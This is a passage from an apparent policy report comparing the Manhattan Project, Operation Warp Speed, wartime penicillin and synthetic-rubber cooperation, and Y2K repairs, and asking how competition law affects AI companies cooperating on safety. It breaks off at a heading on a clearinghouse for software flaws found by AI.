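Estimates of how much material a bomb needed also kept changing. In the summer of 1943 Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, warned that it would take three times as much as previously thought. Groves doubled the size of Y-12. By 1944 neither of the big uranium plants looked able to produce enough bomb-grade uranium alone, so he linked them, using slightly enriched uranium from one process as the raw material for another.

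The simple formula for parallel approaches treats every route as either a success or a failure, so it leaves out the possibility of combining routes that each fall short. At Oak Ridge, Groves combined several such routes to produce enough uranium. He could do this only because they all made the same material.

Bush told Roosevelt in December 1942 that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945. The first test took place on 16 July 1945. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later used uranium, and the one dropped on Nagasaki used plutonium. By the end of the war Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion, roughly four times what OSRD spent in total.

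Whether the spending was worthwhile depends on the danger, which the Americans had badly misjudged. They were racing to build a bomb before Germany did, but Gosling writes that Germany was little nearer to having one at the end of the war than at the beginning. The Allies did not learn this until an intelligence mission in 1944, when most of the plants had already been built. The decision was reasonable given what they knew in 1942. But when the feared loss is that large, the rule for building early will justify almost any expense, and it does not require a government to check whether the fear is correct.

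### DuPont's one-dollar fee

Groves believed that only DuPont could turn the plutonium research into a factory. The company designed and built its own plants, and in the First World War it had built an explosives works in Tennessee and a town for 30,000 people. DuPont hesitated because the work was far outside its experience and would take engineers it could hardly spare. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, its officials told Groves on 10 November 1942, after a week-long review of the research, that they might manage regular production in 1945 if every favourable assumption held, but that the odds were poor.

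Groves appealed to the executives' patriotism and told them the President wanted the work done. The Nuclear Museum quotes Crawford Greenewalt, who became the company's link with the Chicago scientists, as recalling that "it became a question of patriotic duty to do it, so we did."

Under the contract, the government paid DuPont's costs, protected it against any losses or liabilities and took all the patents. DuPont received complete control of the plutonium project and a fee of one dollar. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" for its First World War profits, and its leaders wanted to avoid the same accusation. Time's *How to Make a Buck* put the cost of the Hanford works at $350 million and reported that DuPont waited years for its dollar because the government was slow to terminate the contract.

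By accepting the fee, DuPont gave up a profit and the use of some of its best engineers, but it ran little financial risk because the government bore the cost of possible failure. DuPont promised to leave the atomic weapons business after the war and insisted on handing over Hanford in 1946, even though the Secretary of War pleaded with it to stay.

DuPont therefore had no future reactor business to protect, which may have helped it judge designs fairly. Early in 1943 Greenewalt compared the company's own helium-cooled reactor with a water-cooled one from the Chicago laboratory. He reluctantly decided that the Chicago design was better, and DuPont built it.

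### Secrecy between teams

The Manhattan Project was so secret that many people at its plants learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. The secrecy annoyed the academic scientists, but it allowed Groves to spend enormous sums on unproven methods without a public argument, which is why Gosling calls it "a blessing in disguise".

Separating the teams also had a drawback, as the Navy's thermal diffusion project shows. Roosevelt had told officials to run the bomb effort through the Army and keep the Navy out. Meanwhile, Philip Abelson, a physicist at the Naval Research Laboratory, was enriching uranium by his own method because the Navy wanted atomic power for submarines. Bush and Conant heard about this work in 1942 but thought it would take too long to help with the bomb.

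Groves had lost track of Abelson's progress by late April 1944, when Oppenheimer wrote to suggest a closer look. Groves quickly saw that Abelson's method could supply partly enriched uranium to the struggling Y-12 plant. He ordered a version with 2,142 columns, compared with Abelson's 100, and gave the contractor ninety days to get it running. Part of the delay came from Bush and Conant's judgement in 1942, which was defensible when the other methods were going well. But in early 1944 Groves was desperate for enriched uranium and did not know what another branch of government could offer.

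### Six vaccines on three platforms

On 15 May 2020 the US health and defence departments announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. The Manhattan Project was an explicit inspiration. According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, officials backed several "platforms", or ways of making a vaccine, in case one failed.

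All six vaccines officials chose train the immune system to recognise the spike protein on the surface of the virus. The messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry genetic instructions that cause the body's cells to make the protein. Viral-vector vaccines deliver the instructions inside a harmless virus. Protein vaccines contain the spike protein and an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Officials also wanted good early data, large trials by November 2020, and a manufacturing process that could make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

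| Company | Platform | First production award, for 100 million doses | When the government paid | Position on 27 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, with BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorisation | Authorised 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | At production milestones | Authorised 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | $1 billion | At production milestones | Authorised 27 February 2021 |
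| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | At production milestones | Trial results out, no US application |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | At production milestones | In large trials |
| Sanofi, with GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion | At production milestones | Still in a mid-sized trial |

The six vaccines were not fully independent of one another. If the two on each platform had always succeeded or failed together, the six would have amounted to only three independent attempts. With p at 0.3, the chance of at least one success would then have been 66 per cent instead of 88. A mistake about the spike protein could have made all six fail.

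The vaccine platform that looked safest was the slowest. Manufacturers had long made protein vaccines, for example against hepatitis B, whereas GAO reports that no licensed vaccine had used either of the other two platforms. Yet by late March 2021 regulators had authorised three vaccines, all from the new platforms. Sanofi had to postpone large-scale manufacturing of its protein vaccine because of early trial results. If officials had relied on track record alone, the United States would have had no vaccine that winter.

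### Overlapping the trials

A vaccine normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety, usually in fewer than 100 volunteers. Phase 2 tests effectiveness and short-term side effects in up to several hundred, and phase 3 usually involves hundreds to thousands. Companies tend to run the phases in sequence partly to save money, because a failure in a small trial spares them the cost of a big one.

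With the government sharing the financial risk, companies had less reason to finish one step before starting the next. Every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so before finishing phase 1. One company told GAO that it reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks, when it might normally have taken six months. Some companies ran animal studies alongside human trials, or relied on earlier studies of other vaccines on the same platform. By January 2021, five of the six had begun large-scale manufacturing, though only two had authorisation.

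The companies still gathered initial safety data from small groups before moving to large ones, and they still ran phase 3 trials. The trials behind the first two authorisations showed about 95 per cent efficacy, with a median follow-up of two months after the second dose. The haste left some questions open. For example, one company had no time to find the smallest effective dose and accepted that it might be giving people more vaccine than they needed while supplies were scarce.

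### Advance purchases and who carried the risk

Between March and November 2020, before any of the vaccines had US authorisation, the government made awards worth an estimated $12.8 billion to develop, manufacture or buy the first 600 million doses, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). The spending looks easy to justify, even if the whole sum is counted as lost had the vaccines failed. If the pandemic cost roughly $700 billion a month, as estimated earlier, a 2 per cent chance of ending those losses one month sooner would have been enough. If vaccines could have prevented only a tenth of that month's losses, the chance would have had to be about 18 per cent.

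Pfizer's contract was a pure advance purchase, in which a buyer commits to a product before it exists or is approved. The government agreed to pay $19.50 a dose for 100 million doses, but only after the vaccine was authorised and as doses arrived. If safety or efficacy data had led Pfizer to abandon the vaccine, the government could have ended the deal at no cost. Pfizer took no development money from Warp Speed.

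The other five companies got help with development and then payments as they reached production milestones, whether or not regulators had authorised the vaccine. Moderna, for instance, received $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development work. Its production contract in August set a price of $12.25 a dose, plus a bonus of $3 a dose if the vaccine was authorised by the end of January 2021, and Moderna earned the bonus.

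Counting development money, the purchase price and a bonus, the government paid Moderna $19.55 a dose for the first 100 million doses, almost exactly what Pfizer charged. But the government carried much more of the risk with Moderna. The $19.55 figure slightly overstates Moderna's cost per dose, because the development money also helped to produce later doses, which the government could buy for $16.50.

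The government gained some influence by taking on the extra risk. Its officials could enter the other five companies' factories and see problems as they arose, but they had no such right at Pfizer. The five also agreed to license another manufacturer to supply the government if they went bankrupt or stopped production for business reasons. GAO points out that this fallback did not apply if a company had quality problems or sharply raised its price. Pfizer's contract had no licensing clause, and officials said they could not negotiate one because the government had played no part in developing the vaccine.

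An advance purchase suits a company that can pay for its own research and a product that an outsider can test. The Food and Drug Administration judged whether Pfizer's vaccine worked, so the buyers did not need to supervise its development. Moderna, which had far more public help, got its vaccine authorised only a week later, and nobody can say how long it would have taken without that help.

### Compulsory priority ratings

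Money alone could not always get companies their supplies quickly. Makers of COVID-19 vaccines were waiting four to twelve weeks for supplies that used to ship within one. The US government used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to put priority ratings on their orders. A supplier must fill a rated order ahead of unrated ones if that is necessary to meet the delivery date. Groves had similarly secured a higher priority for the bomb project's materials in 1942, within two days of taking command.

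By December 2020 officials had put ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies. They also helped in less formal ways. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had run the Manhattan Project, oversaw the expansion of vaccine factories, and officials asked the defence department for 16 staff to do quality control at two plants until the plants could hire their own.

Most of the companies told GAO that the ratings had kept supplies coming. But a rating does not create more glass vials or chemicals, and if supply is fixed, other buyers have to wait. Janssen warned that the ratings could cause shortages of other life-saving medicines and encourage companies to hoard supplies. By March 2021 programme officials were reporting that COVID-19 orders had begun to crowd out other medicines, including seasonal flu vaccine. The health department replied that the main cause was worldwide demand. Both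 explanations could be true, and the available figures do not show how much each contributed.

### Distribution, testing and treatment

Supply was slow at first. By 31 January 2021 companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due from Pfizer and Moderna by the end of March. Production then rose from an average of 8 million doses a week before mid-February to 24 million a week afterwards. By 29 March the total, including Janssen's vaccine, had reached 226 million. Spending rose from about $13 billion at the end of 2020 to at least $20 billion by mid-March.

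Vaccinating people was harder than it should have been. State officials often did not know how many doses were coming or when. Federal planners had worked mainly with the states, so some local health departments and clinics took no part in the planning exercises. On 12 January, the health secretary recommended opening vaccination to everyone aged 65 and over, although more doses were not yet available and some states were receiving fewer than they had expected.

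GAO called for a clear national distribution plan in September 2020. The health department made about $340 million available to states and other local authorities to prepare for vaccination, less than 3 per cent of what the government had committed to vaccines by the end of 2020. It scheduled $140 million of that for 15 December, the day after vaccination began.

Gross and Sampat complain that tests, treatments, schools, contact tracing and hospital procedures were neglected. They think a single agency like OSRD might have spread the research effort more sensibly. The National Institutes of Health was slow to redirect its research, partly because it kept to its usual system of reviewing scientists' own proposals.

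They also argue that a new OSRD would have struggled because research capacity is now spread over thousands of companies and hundreds of universities, and because American politics was badly divided in 2020.

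## Getting rival firms to share knowledge

Research capacity spread over many companies is of limited use in a crisis if each company keeps its results to itself, because one laboratory may repeat an experiment that has already failed at another. Officials see this as waste, but the company that failed first may welcome its competitor's delay.

Companies have other reasons for keeping quiet. Neither side can judge what the other's information is worth before hearing it. An inventor who describes an idea too early may lose the chance to patent it, and even a request for help can reveal what a company plans to sell. Rivals who talk too freely may also break competition law.

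Wartime officials used several devices to overcome this reluctance. A trusted broker, an agency with nothing to sell, collected results and passed on whatever would help. Graded confidentiality let companies restrict how widely the broker circulated their most valuable information. A patent pool, in which patent holders license their inventions to one another, reduced the fear of being shut out of a rival's discovery. Antitrust protection reduced the legal risk of cooperating. A guaranteed buyer let a company help its competitors and still sell everything it made.

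### Persuading the penicillin makers

Howard Florey, whose Oxford team had purified penicillin and tried it on patients, came to the United States in the summer of 1941 to find someone who could make it in bulk. A million units, about enough to treat one patient, took some 210 litres of mould broth to make, according to *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry* (Costello, 1966). A. N. Richards, who chaired OSRD's medical committee, invited Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle to a meeting in Washington on 8 October, but the companies were reluctant.

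They changed their minds at a second meeting, ten days after Pearl Harbor. Robert Coghill, of an Agriculture Department laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, reported that adding corn-steep liquor, a by-product of milling, had increased the penicillin yield tenfold. George Merck replied that industry could produce the penicillin if his own laboratories confirmed the result. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, the companies agreed to work separately and report to the committee, which could pass on a company's information with that company's permission.

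This produced less sharing than the committee wanted. Merck and Squibb made their own agreement in February 1942, and Pfizer joined them that September. But in August 1943 Richards told Bush that of seven companies only Merck and Squibb were fully sharing information, and Pfizer was sharing some. "Otherwise, there is no pooling," he wrote, in a letter that Costello quotes.

Clinical testing was easier to centralise because penicillin was so scarce. The companies supplied the committee with the drug, at first free and later at cost. A panel of the National Research Council gave it to hospitals in return for detailed case reports, which eventually covered more than 10,000 patients. This let each company learn whether penicillin worked without running its own trials, and prevented any of them from publishing only the results that suited it. From September 1943 the Food and Drug Administration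 (FDA) also tested every batch for strength, sterility and toxicity, as the FDA official Henry Welch recalled in *Certification of Antibiotics*.

Gross and Sampat write that Richards's committee negotiated antitrust waivers for the companies. The notes to *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (Swann, 1983) show that historians disagree about when the legal risk ended. The Federal Trade Commission dated it to 7 December 1943, when the chairman of the War Production Board signed a proposal for collaboration. Another account puts it at 21 June 1944, but adds that the law had never really threatened the work. By either date, Merck and Squibb had been sharing information for well over a year.

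The War Production Board took charge of penicillin production in 1943. It investigated more than 175 companies and chose 21, though some accounts say 20. The board gave them priority for building materials and controlled where all the penicillin went. Medicines Law & Policy's *Ensuring IP rights aren't a barrier to scaling up* (2021) describes how it also passed on know-how from government research. Sampat's *Intellectual property rights and pharmaceuticals* (2015) goes further, saying the government forced companies to exchange technical information. In return, the companies had a guaranteed market. Most risked their own money on it. Swann counts thirteen companies that paid for their own plants, four that received full government assistance and two that combined the two.

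### How much penicillin they made

| Year | US output (billion units) | Price of 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 | $20 |
| 1944 | 1,663 | About $3.50 by June |
| 1945 | More than 6,800 | Under $1 |
| 1949 | 133,229 | Under 10 cents |
| 1955 | – | Under 2 cents (Army contract) |

The annual output figures come from the American Chemical Society. HistoryNet gives similar figures of 1,633 billion units for 1944 and 7,052 billion for 1945. Gross and Sampat, following an early history, put monthly output at 425 million units in December 1943, 117.5 billion in June 1944 and just under 650 billion in June 1945. The December 1943 figure must have the wrong date, because if companies were making only 425 million units a month by then, after a year of growth, they could have made at most about 5 billion in the whole year.

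Time's *Science*, a news report from June 1944, put output in May 1944 at 100 billion units, 250 times as much as a year earlier, which implies 400 million units in May 1943. The figure of 425 million therefore probably dates from mid-1943. The June 1944 figure agrees well with Time's figure for May.

It is hard to say how much of this growth came from sharing, because new plants, better strains of mould and the move from small flasks to tanks holding thousands of gallons all contributed. Coghill credited methods from his own laboratory with speeding up production 150-fold. Peoria was a public laboratory, and the Agriculture Department licensed its patents free to any qualified company, so some of the most valuable knowledge was never a company's secret.

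### The synthetic rival

OSRD's parallel search for synthetic penicillin gave companies a reason not to build plants to make penicillin from mould. Suppose a plant costs $1 million and earns $500,000 a year for four years, for a profit of $1 million. If there is a 70 per cent chance that a synthetic drug will ruin its market after one year, its expected earnings fall to $950,000. That is less than the plant costs, so the company should not build it, even though the country badly needs the penicillin.

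Merck had seen synthesis make the extraction of vitamin B from natural sources obsolete. Costello argues that patents made synthetic penicillin more attractive still. Nobody could patent natural penicillin itself, whereas a synthetic version might bring patents on both the product and the process. He blames the interest in synthesis for much of the delay between the promising results of late 1941 and plentiful supplies in mid-1944.

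Patents probably deserve less of the blame, because growing mould in huge tanks was difficult. The broth foamed, bacteria got in, and up to two-thirds of the penicillin could be lost during purification. Merck had the clearest reason to wait for a synthetic drug, but it built one of the three largest plants. The prospect of a synthetic drug probably slowed some companies, but no one has measured by how much.

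OSRD finally got the researchers working on synthesis to pool their results through contracts it drew up in late 1943. Companies paid for their own work, which Costello thinks they did to strengthen their claims to patents. They had to exchange all their findings through OSRD. It could decide who owned any invention that came from the exchange, and could require the owner to license it to others for a reasonable royalty. Officials also had some leverage, because they held useful results from universities and from Britain, and the War Production Board could refuse supplies to a company that stayed out.

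A further agreement based patent rights on contribution. The American and British governments and Merck would get free licences to all the relevant patents for any purpose, while companies that had contributed less would get narrower rights. Nobody used the agreement, because the chemists did not find a commercially workable synthesis in time. Their research still helped chemists develop improved penicillins in the 1950s.

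Sharing knowledge during the wartime emergency cost the companies money afterwards. With many producers and no patent on penicillin itself, prices collapsed. Sampat quotes Pfizer's president as saying that making the drug was a quick way to "lose your shirt". To avoid such open competition again, the industry turned to newer antibiotics that it could patent and sell exclusively.

### Malaria and the limits of secrecy

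Japan's capture of Java in 1942 cut off nearly all of America's supply of quinine, the standard treatment for malaria. The search for a substitute suited a broker because thousands of compounds might work and chemists could use each other's failures to narrow their search. OSRD's programme tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. A central office catalogued the results and sent out regular bulletins.

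To get companies to contribute compounds, officials let them submit some in confidence. Gross and Sampat describe the long dispute this caused. William Mansfield Clark, who led the programme, was anxious to protect companies' secrets, while Bush and Richards wanted wider disclosure. Confidentiality brought in more compounds, but it also prevented chemists from building on results they weren't allowed to see. Many companies took part without signing a formal contract, perhaps because they disliked OSRD's stricter patent clause.

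The programme's final survey covered compounds from more than 100 companies and institutions. But the drug that protected the troops was atabrine, a German product already on sale before the war. Soldiers had resisted taking it because of its side effects. After researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective, General Douglas MacArthur more or less ordered his men to take it, and malaria cases had fallen sharply by 1944.

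### Synthetic rubber

Japan's advance also threatened the natural rubber that the United States needed for tyres. On 19 December 1941, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four big tyre companies, Firestone, Goodrich, Goodyear and US Rubber, agreed to share patents and technical information under a government corporation, the Rubber Reserve Company. They settled on a common recipe for synthetic rubber the following March. Standard Oil had legal as well as patriotic reasons to share. That same month it accepted a court decree that opened up its rubber patents, after the Justice Department had attacked its pre-war dealings with the German chemical company IG Farben.

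The government paid for and owned the plants, and private companies ran them. Output of general-purpose synthetic rubber rose from 231 tons in all of 1941 to about 70,000 tons a month in 1945. A common recipe helped because tyre makers could use rubber from any plant, and engineers could apply the solution to a production problem at one plant to the others.

The pool was much better at spreading existing technology than at creating new technology. The economist Robert Solo and the historian Peter Morris studied the programme, which continued until the government sold the plants in 1955, and both doubted that it had produced much that was new for the money. Under the pool, a company that found a better recipe had to give it to its competitors, so it had a reason to save its best ideas for private research. In 1954 Goodrich announced a close copy of natural rubber, which it had developed through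 private work using a German catalyst.

### What competition law forbids

AI companies that want to work together on safety face the same reluctance to share, but their lawyers worry more about competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal "per se", so judges condemn them without hearing any justification. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times what it lost.

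The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, but withdrew them in late 2024 and are now considering replacements. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* proposes protecting collaborations whose members have a combined market share of up to 20 per cent, or 25 per cent for research. This would help small companies but do little for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose combined share surely exceeds either limit.

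### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law behind the priority ratings for vaccine supplies, allows the government to sponsor agreements between competitors. Congress had extended most of the Act only through September 2026, as Lawfare noted, but section 708 has no expiry date. The procedure has six steps:

1. An official acting for the President finds that conditions may threaten national defence, and consults the Attorney General and the chair of the FTC.
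2. The official invites companies to meetings that the government chairs. The usual federal rules for advisory committees do not apply to these consultations, according to the Energy Department's regulations in the eCFR.
3. The companies and officials draft an agreement, and the sponsoring official certifies that it is necessary.
4. The Justice Department must find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose, as a notice in the Federal Register (2026) explains. The agreement can then take effect.
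5. The members adopt "plans of action", which are documented methods for carrying out the agreement. A companion notice in the Federal Register (2026) applies the same test to these.
6. If someone sues a member under the antitrust laws, it can defend itself by showing that it was carrying out the approved agreement. It loses this defence if it was really trying to break those laws.

The government has recently used section 708 for nuclear fuel and munitions. In April 2026 it approved a revised agreement for a consortium of nuclear fuel companies. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Approves Department of Energy Defense Production Act Consortium's Updated* (2026) describes the legal defence as limited and says officials will keep monitoring the group. In June a Pentagon official said the Act was letting munitions suppliers "essentially collude" to solve supply problems, according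 to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep collusion violations through Defense Production Act* (2026).

Both agreements are meant to increase supply. An agreement to hold back an AI model would reduce it, at least for a while. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, so officials could probably sponsor an agreement to counter AI-assisted cyberattacks. Their power to sponsor a general slowdown is much less certain, and no court has ruled on it. The companies cannot start the process themselves, and the Act's legal defence would not protect them from European or British competition law.

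### The cooperative research statutes

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 and later extended it to joint production and to bodies that set standards. Companies sign a written agreement and notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, and the government publishes a notice naming the members and their purpose. Courts must judge a qualifying venture by the rule of reason. If the members have given notice and lose an antitrust case, they pay only the actual damages instead of triple, so a plaintiff who had lost $10 million would receive $10 million instead of $30 million.

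The law does not cover members of a joint venture who exchange information about prices, costs or marketing that the research does not require, or who agree on how to market their separate products. It would cover a joint laboratory that designs tests for deceptive behaviour in AI models, but not a joint decision about when to release those models. Joint research can itself be a way to slow progress, as with the carmakers' agreement on smog research that the Justice Department challenged in 1969.

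Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* objects that formal contracts are often too slow for AI. A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw may need to call someone at another company the same day, but an advance review by the Justice Department can take months. A standing venture with a broad written purpose might cover many such calls, although the companies would have to set it up before they needed it.

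### What AI companies could share or decide together

| Joint action | Ordinary competition law | Cooperative research statutes | Section 708 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks and technical flaws | Probably lawful if they leave out prices and product plans | Useful only within a written venture | Possible if tied to national defence |
| Develop safety tests together | Usually judged by the rule of reason | Good fit | Possible, but probably unnecessary |
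| Require the same tests before release | Depends on the effect on rivals and release dates | Partial cover at best | Possible, but untested |
| Delay or limit releases | Serious risk of being illegal per se | No cover for release decisions | Possible in principle, but very doubtful |

Antitrust concerns have arisen even over the first row of the table. American developers say that Chinese laboratories are copying their models by "distillation", or training a new model on another model's answers. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, has cautiously discussed how to identify distillation. But its director testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from discussing how to counter it. Just Security presents this testimony as evidence that the law is hindering cooperation.

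A joint pause is much harder to defend. In a 2026 essay, Anthropic said that it expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares several ways of arranging this. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, the legal risk is low, but the companies have little reason to trust each other. A formal agreement to stop carries the most legal risk, because it looks like a plain limit on output. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses, carry a level of risk between the two. The commitments, verification and penalties that make a pause credible also help a plaintiff prove that there was an agreement.

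Courts may not accept safety as an excuse under antitrust law. When an association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks that courts might be more receptive to arguments about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would be reluctant to spend years finding out. His cleanest solution is a law requiring every developer to stop at a specified danger level, since companies that obey such a law are not conspiring.

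Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, called the conflict between competition law and AI cooperation underexplored, but it has since received more attention. By November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was asking experts whether a coordinated slowdown in AI development needed special protection or was ordinary safety cooperation.

### The proposed exemption and its critics

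In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members introduced a bill to protect cooperation on six kinds of AI security risk, including weapons, attacks on infrastructure, theft by listed foreign countries and a substantial loss of human control. Companies could share information, help each other and coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI. To be protected, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. They would also have to tell the Justice Department before any coordinated delay, and the department could still ask a court to stop them. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reported in September that the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill.

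Cybersecurity offers a precedent, because companies there had also been afraid to share information. In 2014 the two antitrust agencies announced that sharing information about technical threats was unlikely to be a problem if properly designed, and in 2015 Congress wrote that protection into law. Congress had earlier passed a narrower law covering disclosures about the year 2000 computer bug. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the 2014 statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

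Antitrust officials have mostly been sceptical of an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said the companies seemed to be asking for barriers against challengers, which he called "moat digging". His predecessor Lina Khan thinks existing law can deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law already permits legitimate safety work. The division's current head has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. OpenAI's policy chief also saw no need for a waiver when he announced safety talks with Anthropic and Google in September, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

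These federal assurances cannot stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing. Lawfare reported that Anthropic has said clearer rules would help determine how laboratories can collaborate. But much of the evidence that antitrust law is the main obstacle comes from companies' own staff and lawyers, who may find it more comfortable to blame the law than commercial rivalry. The Just Security article also comes from people with a stake, since their institute advised the bill's sponsors.

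The penicillin case suggests that both obstacles can be real. Merck and Squibb shared their findings before anyone had settled the legal question, while other companies held back because they wanted patents. A narrow exemption for warnings about flaws and attacks looks worthwhile because it would remove a legal excuse for not sharing them, with little harm to competition. The case for exempting joint delays is weaker, since a delay that gives researchers time to make a model safe can also protect the leading companies from a faster rival.

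## Repairing faulty software across an economy

A fix for faulty software is easy to share because copying it costs almost nothing. But every organisation that runs the software has to install the fix, and many must first find out that they use the software. Even if rival companies told each other everything they knew, most of their customers could still be at risk.

The United States has twice tried to coordinate software repairs across its economy. In the late 1990s it had to fix the Y2K date fault before 1 January 2000. Since July 2026 it has run Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, many of which AI models now find. Both efforts deal with product hazards, because software makers introduced the faults. But criminals and hostile governments are looking for the same flaws as Gold Eagle, whereas nobody was using the date fault to break into computers.

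### The date fault

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved scarce memory by storing a year as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. In 1999, a program working out the age of someone born in 1965 subtracted 65 from 99 and correctly got 34. In 2000 it would subtract 65 from 0 and get −65. It might then crash, reject a pension claim or print a wrong bill without warning. Some programs also left out 29 February 2000, because their programmers knew that century years are not usually leap years but forgot the exception for years divisible by 400.

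Failures began well before 2000. In 1997 a Michigan grocer called Produce Palace sued the supplier of its cash registers, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

Engineers had two main ways to repair a program. They could expand every year to four digits, which meant changing the stored records as well. Or they could leave the records alone and add a rule for inferring the century, for example that 00 to 29 means 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 means 1930 to 1999. The rule was much cheaper, but it only postponed the fault, in this example until 2030. Some systems whose rule covered years only up to 2019 failed in January 2020.

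Neither repair was hard to make in a single program. Most of the work was finding the dates in millions of lines of old code, and then testing whether the repaired systems could still exchange data. A bank that had fixed its own computers could still be disrupted by faults in the telephone company's systems.

### The President's Council

President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion on 4 February 1998 and put John Koskinen, a former deputy director of the White House budget office, in charge. The council could not force private companies to make repairs. Koskinen set up more than 25 working groups for sectors such as electricity, finance and telecommunications, each under a federal agency that already dealt with that sector. The agencies relied heavily on trade bodies. The Energy Department, for instance, asked the North American Electric Reliability Council, through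 which power companies coordinate the grid, to survey its members and report on their progress.

The council published summaries of these surveys through 1999. The surveys relied on companies' own answers, which is a weakness. Federal agencies faced closer scrutiny, because the budget office reported on them every quarter and a House subcommittee gave them letter grades. The budget office told agencies to finish repairing their most important systems by 31 March 1999, to leave nine months for testing. The agencies had repaired 92 per cent of these systems by that date, and 99.9 per cent by mid-December.

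Companies' lawyers had often advised them to say nothing, since a company that wrongly called its product ready could be sued. Congress responded with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which Clinton signed on 19 October 1998. The Act generally barred plaintiffs from using a company's readiness disclosure to prove the faults it described. Someone suing over a false statement had to show that the company knew it was false or had been reckless. The Act also gave limited antitrust protection to companies that shared repairs. A second law, in July 1999, required most plaintiffs to give a seller up to 90 days to respond and fix the fault before suing.

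The council had weak powers, but the effort was not entirely voluntary. Bank regulators examined every federally insured bank for readiness, and the Securities and Exchange Commission required listed companies to tell investors about their date problems. Large firms told suppliers to prove they were ready or lose the business. Funding for the work included $3.35 billion in emergency funds that Congress provided for federal repairs in the autumn of 1998.

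### What it cost and what still failed

The US Commerce Department put American spending on the year 2000 problem at about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001, or roughly $365 per resident. The federal government's share was about $8.5 billion. Gartner, a research company, estimated worldwide spending at $300 billion to $600 billion. These totals are uncertain because many organisations included new computers that they would soon have needed anyway.

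Very little went wrong on the day. A ground station that processed images from American spy satellites stopped working for several hours. In a worse failure, which took months to discover, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff noticed crashes at once, but plausible wrong answers could go unnoticed, so the list of known failures is probably incomplete.

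### Disaster averted or danger exaggerated

GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) credits the uneventful change of date to cooperation between Congress, federal agencies, state and local governments, and business. GAO thought critical services could have failed if any of them had neglected the problem. It praised practices such as making a complete inventory of systems, bringing in independent reviewers and planning for failure. But GAO had spent years pressing agencies to do this work, and its summary does not compare the results with those in places that did less.

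Italy started its Y2K repairs late, and Russia did comparatively little. In December 1999 the US State Department was worried enough to offer some embassy staff and their families flights out of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova. None of these countries suffered serious disruption, and nor did the many small American firms that had done almost nothing. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that governments had persuaded themselves to overspend, and that waiting to repair whatever broke would have been cheaper for most systems.

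That is good evidence against the wilder forecasts of failing power grids and empty shops, but weaker evidence against the repairs as a whole, because Russian industry depended less on computers than American industry did and late starters benefited from work done elsewhere. When an American supplier corrected its operating system, or found that a type of factory controller did not use the date, its Italian customers benefited too.

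Suppose an early country spends $80 on fixing products used worldwide and $20 on checking machinery that turns out to be fine. A late country buys the fixed products and skips the checks. Comparing the two shows that the $20 was unnecessary, but not whether the $80 was.

The billing, payroll and payment systems failed in tests, so they probably did need repair, but much of the checking of machinery was probably wasted. Nobody has worked out how much of the $100 billion went to each. Some of the waste was hard to avoid, because in 1997 engineers did not yet know which machines were safe.

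### A clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds

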